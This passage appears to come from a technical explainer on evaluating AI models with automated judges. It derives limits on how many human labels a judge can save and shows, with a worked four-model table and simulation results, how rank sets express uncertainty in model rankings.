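A short calculation for pass/fail verdicts shows where the half comes from. Suppose a candidate's answers and a judge's verdicts are each right 80% of the time. Among judges that are better than chance, the most useful one makes all its mistakes by failing good answers, and its ρ² is 0.375. For a candidate with a true pass rate π of at least one half and an equally accurate judge, the largest possible saving is 1 − 1/(2π), which approaches one half only as π approaches 1.

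The limit doesn't apply when the judge is much better than the candidate. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 would save about 63% of the labels for a candidate that is right 60% of the time, but only 25% for one that is right 95% of the time. Judges therefore help least with the newest and strongest models, which are often the ones evaluators most want to rank.

### Reporting every rank a candidate could hold

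After all this, some pairs may still be too close to order. A *rank set* lists every rank that a candidate could hold given what the evaluator knows. If there are K candidates, it runs from

1 + the number of rivals that are certainly better

to

K − the number of rivals that are certainly worse.

When each candidate has an interval for its true pass rate, a rival is certainly better if its whole interval lies above the candidate's. Suppose two more candidates, N and Z, join H and L, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are again at least 0.8 for every candidate:

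| Candidate | Judged pass rate | True pass rate | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.98 | 1 to 2 |
| H | 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.81 | 1 to 3 |
| L | 0.55 | 0.44 to 0.69 | 2 to 4 |
| Z | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 3 to 4 |

N is certainly better than L and Z, and H is certainly better than Z. The other three pairs are undecided. If the evaluator also assumes strong constancy, every pair is decided and the four models rank from 1 to 4 without ties. Checking only whether intervals overlap would miss this, so under constancy the evaluator needs to compare each pair directly.

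With finite data, the intervals must also allow for sampling error, and they must all hold at once. In 1,000 simulations by Ameur and colleagues, rank sets built from such intervals always contained every candidate's true rank, but ranking candidates by interval midpoints never recovered the exact order.

Related questions can make rank sets too narrow. In another simulation, eight equally good systems attempted ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. Treating all 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false ranking 18.8% of the time. Allowing for the similarity of tasks from the same project reduced this to 3.5%.

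Rank sets can also help an evaluator decide where to use labels. In the table, only N and H could rank first, so an evaluator looking for the best model can audit those two and skip L and Z.
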